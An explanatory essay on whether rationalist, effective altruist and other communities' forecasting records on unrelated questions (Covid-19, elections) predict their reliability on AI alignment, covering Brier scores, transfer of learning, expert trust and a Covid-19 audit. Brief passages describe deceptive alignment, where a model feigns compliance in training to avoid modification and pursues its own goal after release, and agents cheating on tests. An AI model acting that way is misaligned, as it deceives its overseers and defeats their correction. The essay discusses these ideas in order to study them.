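# Does a community's track record on unrelated questions predict its reliability on AI alignment?

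## What is being asked, and how a track record is measured

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers intend. Developers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train systems on stand-ins such as human approval. A system can do well on the stand-in while doing something nobody wanted. It may also behave well in testing but differently once people rely on it.

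People who think about AI alignment disagree about how serious the problem is. Some expect that systems much more capable than today's will escape human control unless someone finds a way to prevent it, and that this could cause human extinction. Others think this is speculation and expect ordinary engineering to deal with faults as they appear. Both camps include able people who sound sure of themselves. A legislator, a donor or a student choosing a career may hear both views and have no way to check either, because the arguments depend on technical details of how models learn and on guesses about machines that nobody has built.

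So outsiders often ask about the people instead, such as whether they took Covid-19 seriously before others did, whether they trusted a financier who turned out to be a fraud, and how well they forecast elections and wars. The reasoning is that people who were right about such things are more likely to be right about AI. It applies both to people who fear the danger and to people who dismiss it. Whether it is good reasoning depends on what "right about AI" means, how a track record is measured, and how well accuracy in one subject predicts accuracy in another.

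### Four kinds of alignment judgment

Some judgments about alignment are forecasts that can be checked within a few years. One example is that an AI company will withdraw a released model before 2030 because the model deceived its users. Anyone can write down a probability for that now and later compare it with what happens.

Other judgments are about whether a safety method works on current models. For example, a researcher might claim that a second model reading a coding agent's written reasoning catches most of the agent's attempts to cheat on its tests. Experiments can check this, often quickly, but a method that works on one model may fail on its successor.

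Much of the public argument is about systems more capable than any that exist. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they called deceptive alignment, in which a model in training pursues a goal its developers did not intend, but behaves as they wish because that is the best way to avoid modification. It would then pursue its own goal after release. Experiments on present models provide some evidence about whether a far more capable system would do this, but they can't settle the question.

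Finally, there are judgments about what goals a system should have. Some AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave, and whoever writes them has to decide, for example, whether an assistant should help an adult with something legal that will probably harm that adult. People can argue about this well or badly, but no future event will prove one of them right.

One person can be good at some of these kinds of judgment and poor at others. An engineer may know which safety methods work but have no special insight into what an assistant should value. Calling someone "reliable on alignment" is therefore vague unless we say which kind of judgment we mean.

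### The communities

Five groups come up again and again in these disputes.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of the blog *Overcoming Bias* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Its members try to reason better in general, not only about AI. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes its organiser's intense curiosity about what works for "raising the sanity waterline and making people more rational". This broad aim is one reason outsiders look at the community's record on subjects other than AI.

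Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. The movement's main causes include global poverty, animal welfare and reducing risks from AI. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey in which roughly 1,850 respondents ranked such causes, and notes that these priorities shape funding decisions, so effective altruists' beliefs about AI affect where money goes.

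Most academic machine learning researchers work on problems other than alignment. Staff of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind see models before the public does, but their careers and often their wealth depend on those models.

Superforecasters are a different sort of group because they were selected for their accuracy. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes the original superforecasters, who came from the top 2% each year in a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. They had backgrounds in law, pharmacy, photography, mathematics and many other fields. None was a subject expert in the sense that matters here, because the questions covered more topics than any one person could master.

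The groups overlap. Of about 540 LessWrong users who said in 2023 whether they were effective altruists, 28% said yes and 35% said "sorta". About 16% of users worked or studied in AI. Paul Christiano could be counted in several groups, since he earned a doctorate at Berkeley, led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and has long written about alignment on LessWrong. A statement about "the rationalists' record" or "the industry's record" therefore depends a good deal on who is counted.

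### How to score a record

Scoring a forecast requires a clear event, a date and a number. Words like "likely" are not enough, because their meaning varies from person to person and, even for the same person, from one subject to the next. In earlier experiments that Mellers and colleagues review, people took a "good chance" of having cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain.

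Forecasts stated as numerical probabilities can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning, but those forecasts would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

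The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, rewards both virtues. It is the mean squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* writes as

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

where N is the number of events, fₜ is the probability the forecaster gave to event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

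The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. Much of the research on forecasting tournaments still uses that scale. For yes-or-no questions, halving the score converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. All the scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, call the rule "strictly proper", which means that forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. It is easy to see why. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

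p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Brier thought a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

Two imaginary forecasters answer the same five questions. The cautious one knows only that about 60% of events like these happen, while the bold one has an opinion about each event.

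| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared gap | Bold forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts interest rates by June | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Governing party wins the election | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Two countries sign a trade deal this year | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Outbreak reaches a second continent | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
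| Ceasefire lasts until winter | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since three of the five events happened, but has no discrimination. The bold forecaster is overconfident, because only three of the four events given 90% happened. But the bold forecaster also correctly singled out the outbreak as less likely, which improved their score more than the overconfidence hurt it.

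Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give a formula that makes the bookkeeping exact. Sort the forecasts into groups k, each holding the nₖ forecasts that share a probability fₖ. Let ōₖ be the share of events in the group that happened, and ō the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

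The first term is calibration error. The second, which is subtracted, is what statisticians call resolution, and it measures how well the forecasts separate more frequent events from less frequent ones. Resolution is close to discrimination, but a forecaster who sorted events perfectly backwards would also have high resolution, along with a large calibration error. The last term, variability, depends only on the questions. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the cautious forecaster and 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17 for the bold one.

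Real forecasters can resemble the bold one. Brier reports 85 rain forecasts by US Weather Bureau staff. It rained about half the time when they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and about 7% of the time when they put it under 20%. They were far too sure of rain, but they could clearly tell wet periods from dry ones. A reader who knows about this kind of overconfidence can correct for it fairly easily by lowering the stated chances, but no such correction is possible for forecasts that carry no information.

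Comparing forecasting records can mislead because some events vary more than others and are harder to predict. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues note that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. A person who says 2% about a long series of events that each happen 2% of the time will score about 0.02, which looks very good but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. A score is therefore informative only when compared with other people's scores on the same questions. A community's scores should be compared with those of similar people outside it.

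A track record based on few questions can also mislead. If the trade deal in the table had fallen through, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.33 and the cautious one 0.28, reversing their ranking. Something similar happened in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues analysed in 2014. One question was whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates over time. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams trained in probability scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, although such teams were more accurate over the whole tournament. If a community is known for a single good or terrible forecast, that forecast is about as informative about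 its accuracy as this question was about the teams'.

### Near and far transfer

Suppose a community has forecast epidemics, elections and the price of oil more accurately than a fair comparison group, over many questions. Anyone who trusts it more on alignment for that reason is assuming that whatever made it accurate on those subjects also makes it accurate on alignment.

Psychologists call this carrying-over "transfer". In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) define near transfer as transfer between very similar situations, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old one. Far transfer connects situations that seem remote. Their example is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to investment or politics. They admit that "near" and "far" are intuitive labels without an exact measure of distance.

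Near transfer is much more common than far transfer. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike tested the belief that Latin disciplines the mind and found that pupils who had studied it did no better in their other subjects. People may fail to transfer a skill even between problems with the same logical structure. Those who have learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, usually fail to notice that a story about three monsters passing crystal globes is the same puzzle. Once somebody points out the connection, they can use what they know.

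Perkins and Salomon explain this pattern with two mechanisms. The "low road" is a practised response triggered by familiar surroundings, which is how a car driver manages a rented truck. The "high road" requires a person to work out a general principle and look for places to apply it. It can work in much less familiar situations, but it takes effort that people often don't make. A forecaster who starts every new question by asking how often such things have happened before is using the high road. That habit can be applied to new subjects, but it helps only where the forecaster can find a suitable set of past cases.

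None of this shows that far transfer is impossible. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, finds substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and no evidence either way under others, because nobody has tested them. The review distinguishes nine dimensions along which two situations can differ, and rejects a single effect size for far transfer. On this view, the question of whether good judgment transfers is well posed only if it specifies both situations.

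Research on transfer is mostly about whether learning one thing helps with another. A community's record on unrelated questions might predict its reliability on alignment even if nobody in it had learned anything, for example because its members were unusually intelligent or open-minded to begin with. This report still treats such a prediction as far transfer, because the record comes from tasks quite unlike alignment.

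How far a forecasting record carries over to AI alignment depends on the kind of judgment. Estimating the chance that a company will withdraw a model before 2030 is similar to a tournament forecaster's usual work, even if the subject is unfamiliar. The question has a date, and news reports bear on the answer. Judging whether a safety method works requires technical knowledge, which a record of forecasting elections doesn't demonstrate. Predicting deceptive alignment in a system nobody has built also requires that knowledge, and the forecaster has no past cases or prompt feedback to learn from. Deciding what an assistant should value does not involve forecasting.

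## The argument from an outside record, premise by premise

A legislator who hears two confident specialists disagree about AI is in what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the novice/2-expert situation. The novice has no reliable opinions on the subject and no time to become an expert, but must still decide whom to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as necessarily blind, but Goldman argued in *Experts* (2001) that novices can sometimes have good reasons to prefer one expert to another, and he discussed five kinds of evidence they might use.

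### What a novice can go on

A novice can listen to the experts' arguments, count how many other experts agree with each one's position, look at credentials and peers' appraisals, ask who has an interest in the answer, and check who has been right before.

Goldman finds problems with most of these. Arguments between experts consist largely of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth novices can't check. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That is some evidence that the first expert knows more, but a practised debater can give the same impression.

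Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both experts have something at stake. In the dispute over AI, company staff do, and so do the charities that warn about the danger, because they need donors who believe in it.

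Counting experts goes wrong when they copy one another. Goldman demonstrates this with Bayes's rule, which tells people how far to change a degree of belief when they get new evidence. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. How strongly this supports H depends on the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If X would believe H with probability 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false, the ratio is 2, and a novice who began at 50% should move to 67%. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should take account of a further ratio:

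P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, this ratio is also 2, and the novice should move up to 80%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y adopts only 80% of X's opinions but is equally likely to adopt true and false ones. A thousand forum users who took their views on AI from the same few essays therefore add little evidence beyond those essays, and a thousand engineers who took their dismissal of the danger from one famous colleague add little beyond that colleague's opinion. Credentials have a similar weakness, because established experts award them for mastering the methods and beliefs that those experts already consider fundamental.

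Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check an expert's old answers even if they couldn't have worked them out themselves, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a person who has no idea how to mend an air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the expert had to pick from a huge number of possible answers, as a doctor does in choosing one medicine out of tens of thousands. It is a more plausible explanation for a few correct answers to yes-or-no questions, which are the basis of many communities' reputations for foresight.

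If some experts have proved themselves in such checks, the people they train or recommend are probably competent too. But Goldman admits that novices often can't get track records. A juror, for example, has no chance to investigate the expert witnesses in a trial.

Each of Goldman's examples stays within one subject. His astronomer earns trust about eclipses by predicting eclipses. There is little comparable record on alignment, because many of the most important claims concern systems that nobody has built, so people look at forecasts of pandemics or elections instead. They need a further reason to think that accuracy in those forecasts is evidence of reliability on AI, and Goldman's argument doesn't provide one.

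### Links between fields

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher offers a possible reason in his account of how scientists decide how much authority to give one another. In direct calibration, scientists compare a colleague's claims with their own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, they rely on third parties whom they have already assessed directly. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* extends the idea to outsiders and whole fields.

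Nguyen calls a domain "obvious" if an ordinary adult can tell whether its practitioners succeed. Anyone can see whether an axe hits its target or whether a car starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Aeronautical engineering as a whole is also obvious. Most passengers couldn't follow the calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, so they have reason to trust the profession and the licences it grants. In a "subtle" domain, outsiders can't judge success this way. Nguyen admits, for example, to being unable to tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

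Some subtle domains are linked to obvious ones. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on its results, and anyone can tell that reactors run and bombs explode. That gives outsiders reason to trust the engineers and, through them, the physicists. Once outsiders trust the field, they also have some reason to trust how it ranks its members.

Nguyen calls a domain that is both subtle and isolated a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. Morality and aesthetics are among the most likely examples. An immoral person won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field depends on the judgments of jazz critics. People with poor judgment in such a domain tend to choose bad advisers, who make their judgment worse, even if everyone involved is honest and hard-working. Isolation comes in degrees, and a field such as high finance may be so hard for outsiders to check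 that it is almost an island for a time. How isolated alignment is depends on the alignment question.

Working reactors are good evidence about physics because the engineers use the physicists' results. If those results were badly wrong, the reactors probably wouldn't work. In terms of Goldman's ratio, working reactors are much more likely if the physics is right than if it is wrong. (This applies mainly to the physics that the engineers use. A reactor could run perfectly well while theorists were mistaken about some exotic particle.)

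Suppose instead that particle physicists often won chess tournaments. That would suggest they are clever, and clever people may be somewhat more likely to get physics right. But nobody uses particle physics to choose a chess move, so the physicists could win just as many games if their theories were false. The ratio would be only slightly above 1.

A community's outside record is more like the chess victories than the reactors. LessWrong users who forecast an epidemic don't use any result about deceptive alignment, so a successful forecast doesn't confirm one. The argument from an outside record relies on a weaker link than Nguyen's, which is only that the same people think about both subjects, perhaps in similar ways. A company that kept its products under control with a method from alignment research would provide a link of the stronger kind, but its success would mainly support that method.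 It would be much weaker evidence for the same researchers' predictions about superhuman machines.

### Experts outside their field

People who excel in one subject sometimes go badly wrong in another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls people who judge matters outside their field of expertise "trespassers." One of his examples, quoted in the LessWrong post *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. When researchers tested the treatment and found that it lacked the promised effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. According to Ballantyne, trespassers go wrong because they lack either the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it well.

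Pauling had an excellent outside record, but it did not make him reliable on vitamins. Someone who trusts a group about AI because it was right about a virus may be making the same mistake as people who bought vitamin C because Pauling recommended it.

But as Watson (2022) points out, Ballantyne thinks trespassing is only usually bad. The natural defence of a trespasser is that their skills carry over. A statistician with no medical training might find a real error in a drug trial, because the error is statistical. Some skills apply even more widely. Ballantyne observes that Socrates could show that eminent Athenians were overreaching by drawing out contradictions in what they said. A person may not need to know a subject to see that two statements about it conflict.

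Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers can use this defence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they think a trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. That means taking other people's opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously. A brilliant election forecaster who gave opinions on AI without finding out what machine learning researchers know would fail this test, as would a machine learning researcher who dismissed the arguments about future systems without studying them.

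Another reply is to ask who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Noah Smith, an economics writer, raises this question in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, where he reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their intellectual lane. It is a serious difficulty for alignment, because machine learning researchers can accuse rationalists of trespassing on computer science, and people who have spent years on alignment can make the same accusation against a machine learning professor who has never worked on it. Calling someone a trespasser therefore doesn't settle whom to believe. We still have to ask what skills each group has and whether they are useful for alignment.

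### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell had to decide how much an outside record mattered. People kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute, a small charity closely associated with Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to ensure that the first AI vastly more intelligent than humans would have goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky (2012), who helped run GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the charity.

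Much of his critique was about the Institute's ideas. For example, he thought it had neglected the possibility of "tool" AI, which would recommend actions as Google Maps recommends routes and leave the decision to people. But he also judged the people, because the Institute was trying something unproven and a donor had to bet on its general competence. He found its endorsements unimpressive and was bothered by a theft of $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080.

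He also saw no good evidence that the Institute's staff and supporters were unusually rational in general, a belief he found common among them. They had pointed him to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality. Karnofsky enjoyed the essays, but compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which don't show that their author can play. The best evidence of superior general rationality, he wrote, would be "objectively impressive achievements" such as successful businesses, prestigious awards and clear innovations, or the accumulation of wealth and power. The Institute's people had less of this evidence than he would expect from anyone qualified to teach rationality.

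In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, conceded that it had until recently lacked basic things, including a strategic plan and a working donor database. He said that much of the advice it needed was in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that the obstacle had often been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

Muehlhauser rejected Karnofsky's test in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that rationality, as cognitive scientists measure it, is only a weak predictor of success, other things being equal, and that inheriting a billion dollars would be a more reliable route. He also argued that developing commercial products would have distracted the Institute from its mission. He thought its staff were more rational than most people, but said that they, himself included, had often overestimated their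 own rationality. Karnofsky still thought that rationality strongly predicts success among well-educated people whose basic needs are met.

Muehlhauser was right that achievements are a poor measure of judgment. People get rich through luck, hard work and connections as well as by being right, and many people with excellent judgment never try to get rich. A long list of scored forecasts would have been better evidence than a fortune or a series of essays. But he also conceded that the Institute had failed at ordinary tasks for which good advice was cheap and easy to find, and those failures are a different kind of bad outside record.

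Four years later Karnofsky, by then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the grantmaker planned to make those risks a major priority. He described in detail how he changed his mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. We can use that account to ask whether any outside record helped persuade him.

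The most important reason had nothing to do with a track record. In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that the experts who ignored the Institute had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked on machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to Karnofsky very similar to the Institute's. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it, but it won much favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not convince him, and no researcher he knew of used the argument about tools that he had made himself. A conference on AI safety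 in Puerto Rico confirmed his impression that the strong counterarguments did not exist. He had also learned more about machine learning, and now thought it might be easier to build AI systems that act for themselves than to build tools.

The community's record elsewhere played a smaller part. Between 2013 and 2015 Open Philanthropy chose causes by its own criteria and came to favour several that effective altruists were already excited about, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. Several of the community's organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than Karnofsky would have predicted, and MIRI had improved. He described the effect of these accomplishments on his views as "moderate rather than drastic". As he came to think better of the community, he became more inclined to believe it had thought its arguments through, including those about AI.

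Karnofsky judged effective altruists' opinions against his own, which is direct calibration, rather than scoring their forecasts against events. Both came to favour work on pandemics, but this shows only that they agreed. He also counted the community's early attention to AI risk as one of the main reasons to respect it, so anyone who then took that respect as a further reason to believe the community about AI would be counting the same evidence twice. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) acknowledged that his changes of view had partly driven one another, and said he wasn't certain that they were correct.

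He had also moved away from his old test. He now thought that people with impressive achievements were often too busy to think carefully about subjects far from their work, and that the mental habits behind their success couldn't make up for this. He had concluded that no established field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

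That makes them experts in only one of the two senses Goldman distinguishes. Experts in the weak sense know the evidence and arguments in a field, while experts in the strong sense also know many of the right answers. Years of thought can make someone an expert in the weak sense, but the outsider wanted to know whether they had also reached the right answers.

### The four premises

Someone who wants to infer that a community is reliable on alignment from its record on other subjects needs four premises:

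1. The community has been more accurate on those subjects than a fair comparison group.
2. This reflects skill, and the people and methods behind the record are also behind the community's views on alignment.
3. The skill carries over to distant subjects.
4. Questions about alignment reward that skill.

If all four premises are true, the community is more likely than the comparison group to be right about alignment, but both groups could still be more likely wrong than right.

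The first premise is the easiest to check, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a fair comparison. LessWrong users are mostly well educated and follow the news closely, so it would be unsurprising if they forecast better than the general public. An early warning of an epidemic is less impressive if many doctors and stock traders gave the same warning that week.

The second premise can fail even if the record is excellent. The community may have been lucky, or its good forecasts and its views on alignment may come from different members. A forum might owe its reputation on epidemics to three biologists who have never written about AI. One person may also use different methods for different subjects. If someone forecasts elections by averaging polls but forecasts AI by reasoning from a few abstract principles, their success with elections doesn't test the method they use for AI.

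A defender of trespassers relies on the third premise. It differs from the fourth because a skill can carry over without helping, as when a forecaster looks for similar past cases and finds none. The fourth premise is more plausible for some kinds of alignment judgment than for others.

Each premise is a matter of degree. If the skill carries over only slightly, even a superb record justifies only slightly more trust.

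### From failures to distrust

People also argue in the opposite direction, as the economist Tyler Cowen did when he drew a lesson about effective altruists' warnings of human extinction from their failure to foresee the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This negative version needs parallel premises:

1. The community has been less accurate than a fair comparison group.
2. This reflects a lack of skill, and the people and methods behind the errors are also behind the community's views on alignment.
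3. The weakness carries over to distant subjects.
4. Questions about alignment expose that weakness.

One embarrassing mistake doesn't establish the first premise. When Muehlhauser described the Institute's disorganised past, a commenter who had seen several other nonprofits take years to become professional replied that it had been "quite normal". If so, we can learn little from its disorganisation about how it compares with other charities. The second premise might fail too, if the people who neglected the accounts were not the ones who worked on the theory.

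The same standard has to apply to successes and failures. A critic who says that good election forecasts are irrelevant to AI because forecasting skill doesn't carry over can't then treat bad investments as relevant without explaining the difference. An admirer who cites a community's early warning about a pandemic has to count its blunders too. Likewise, if a sceptic of AI risk has a long history of wrong predictions about inflation, those predictions need to pass all four tests before they count against the sceptic's views on AI.

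A community's failures on unrelated questions may sometimes predict its reliability on alignment better than its successes do. Successes often depend on knowledge of one subject, while some failures come from habits that could do damage anywhere, such as hiding mistakes or ignoring critics. A group that covers up its errors about money may well cover up its errors about AI. But this inference needs evidence that the group has that particular habit and that the habit affects its work on alignment.

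Even a sound argument for distrusting a community is not evidence that AI is safe. An unreliable community is about as likely to believe in a danger that doesn't exist as in one that does. Goldman's ratio is then close to 1, so the community's belief should barely change a novice's opinion. That belief would be evidence of safety only if the community were more likely to believe in the danger when there was none. A donor who stops trusting the rationalists about AI should return to the opinion they would have held without the rationalists' testimony, based on the arguments themselves and on what everyone else who has studied them believes.

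## What the rationalist and effective altruist record shows

The first premise of the argument from an outside record is that a community has been more accurate than a fair comparison group. Rationalists and effective altruists are the obvious communities to test because both their admirers and their critics often cite their record. Admirers point to Covid-19 and Bitcoin, while critics point to FTX and some predictions that Eliezer Yudkowsky made when he was young.

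A fair audit requires more than citing cases like these. It would use only claims published before the event, since almost everyone remembers having worried about a disaster after it happens. It would include every claim of a given kind, such as all the forecasts members entered in a contest, not just the remembered ones. It would also compare those claims with what similar people outside the community were saying at the time. Only one of the cases below comes close to meeting all these conditions, and it is much less famous than the others.

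### Covid-19

Rationalists were praising their own response to Covid-19 before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In *Seeing the Smoke*, posted on February 27, 2020, the blogger Jacob Falkovich recalled a 1960s experiment in which people stayed in a room filling with smoke because the others there seemed calm. He thought most Americans were reacting to the coronavirus in the same way, while rationalists on Twitter had been excitedly discussing its spread since January. LessWrong republished the post the next day, and some members still cite the pandemic as evidence of the community's good judgment.

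A critic who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Yarrow checked the dates for *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* and concluded that it did not. By the time the first relevant post appeared on LessWrong, shops in New York and several other cities had already sold out of face masks. That post was cautious, and its author, a self-described "prepper", recommended vitamins. LessWrong users didn't express serious worry in their posts until the second half of February, when investors and health officials were becoming worried too.

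Yarrow mainly counted posts on LessWrong, but some members of these communities spoke up earlier elsewhere. On January 26, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* put the chance that the virus would kill more than 50 million people within a year at over 2%. A week later, the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode, *What we do and don’t know about the 2019-nCoV coronavirus*. On February 17, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. After thinking about this, Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares before share prices fell by about a third. Others in the community were slower. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known rationalist blogger, posted *Coronavirus* (2020), which included advice on stocking up, on March 2. He warned readers that some of it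 would almost certainly be wrong.

Specialists had started assessing the COVID-19 outbreak earlier. *Experts shmexperts* (2020) sets out what epidemiologists at Imperial College London and several amateur commentators wrote as the outbreak grew. On January 25, Imperial estimated that each infected person would infect 2.6 others. The economist Robin Hanson, who founded *Overcoming Bias*, realised in the first half of February that the virus would spread widely.

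| Date in 2020 | Rationalists and effective altruists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| January 24–27 | A forum post gives a chance of over 2% to more than 50 million deaths | Imperial estimates how fast the virus spreads; 37% of Americans tell pollsters they are very concerned about it spreading in the US |
| February 2–5 | 80,000 Hours releases its episode; LessWrong gets its second post on the virus | The *New York Times* reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
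| February 17 | Yudkowsky asks about the markets | US share prices are close to a record high |
| February 25–26 | LessWrong users discuss when to cancel a workshop | US health officials warn of severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency; Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food |
| February 27–28 | *Seeing the Smoke* appears | Parts of northern Italy are in lockdown |
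| March 2 | Alexander posts advice on preparing | Shoppers have emptied shelves in several US states |

These dates don't show that the public was as alert as the forum. In the January poll, many people also said they were worried about Ebola and Zika, though fewer than for the new virus, so some of their concern was probably general unease about foreign diseases. Some news reports that winter told readers to worry about seasonal flu rather than the new virus.

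The January 26 forecast shows how hard this record is to score. Covid-19 killed far fewer than 50 million people in its first year, so a forecast of 2% gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who had dismissed the outbreak and said 0% would have scored even better. The post is impressive because its author took the virus seriously in January, which a Brier score on that question doesn't measure.

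Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, was heavily involved in effective altruism. In April 2020, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* that many effective altruists he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts. But he also complained of a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" in the movement's discussions, and said that people who knew a lot about the subject were finding those discussions repulsive. For example, several members had worked out for themselves a correction, already in most textbooks, that adjusts death rate estimates for patients who had caught the disease but hadn't yet had time to die.

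Confident attacks on the British government's strategy particularly annoyed Lewis. He had read the government's scientific advice and thought its advisers had identified what mattered weeks before the effective altruists did. He said that even if the critics turned out to be right, it would be by chance.

Lewis made mistakes too. He doubted that the public should wear cloth masks, and his critics later pointed out that they had turned out to be better than nothing. Years later, he was still fairly sure that both communities had done better than the general population. He found it much harder to say whether they had done better than health authorities, since anyone could pick embarrassing examples from either side, such as some effective altruists putting copper tape on surfaces in their buildings.

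Even members with relevant expertise often left no forecasts to check. David Manheim, a superforecaster who specialises in biosecurity, listed his mistakes in *A personal interim covid 19 postmortem*. He had argued for years for better pandemic preparation, but on most platforms he made no forecasts about the specific questions until at least mid-March.

The most prominent person to vouch for the community's record is Dominic Cummings, who was then chief adviser to the British prime minister. He credits rationalist writers with convincing him that the country had to change its coronavirus policy. One forum user, replying to Yarrow, argued that what the rationalists were saying therefore can't have been obvious. Another answered that Cummings happened to read rationalist blogs and probably didn't read forums for preppers, so preppers had no chance of getting the credit. Similarly, Kim Kardashian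 once persuaded Donald Trump to pardon a prisoner, which is evidence of her access to him but not of expertise in criminal justice. Yarrow adds that the government didn't advise people to avoid non-essential contact until March 16, more than two weeks after Falkovich's post, and by then hundreds of scientists were publicly demanding stricter measures.

Other defenders say the community gave good practical advice. One remembers telling their parents to wear masks in an airport because rationalist sources advised it, when the US government didn't. That advice was better than the government's, but officials may have been trying to save masks for hospitals, and they also had to worry about causing panic. In August 2020, some rationalists released microCOVID, an online calculator for the risks of everyday activities. People found it useful, but similar calculators had been available since May,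 and it came far too late to predict the pandemic.

On this evidence, many rationalists and effective altruists were somewhat ahead of the general public and behind the epidemiologists. We don't know whether they were ahead of similar people. Yarrow suggests comparing them with computer science students at Berkeley who have never heard of LessWrong, but nobody has made a comparison like that.

### Bitcoin

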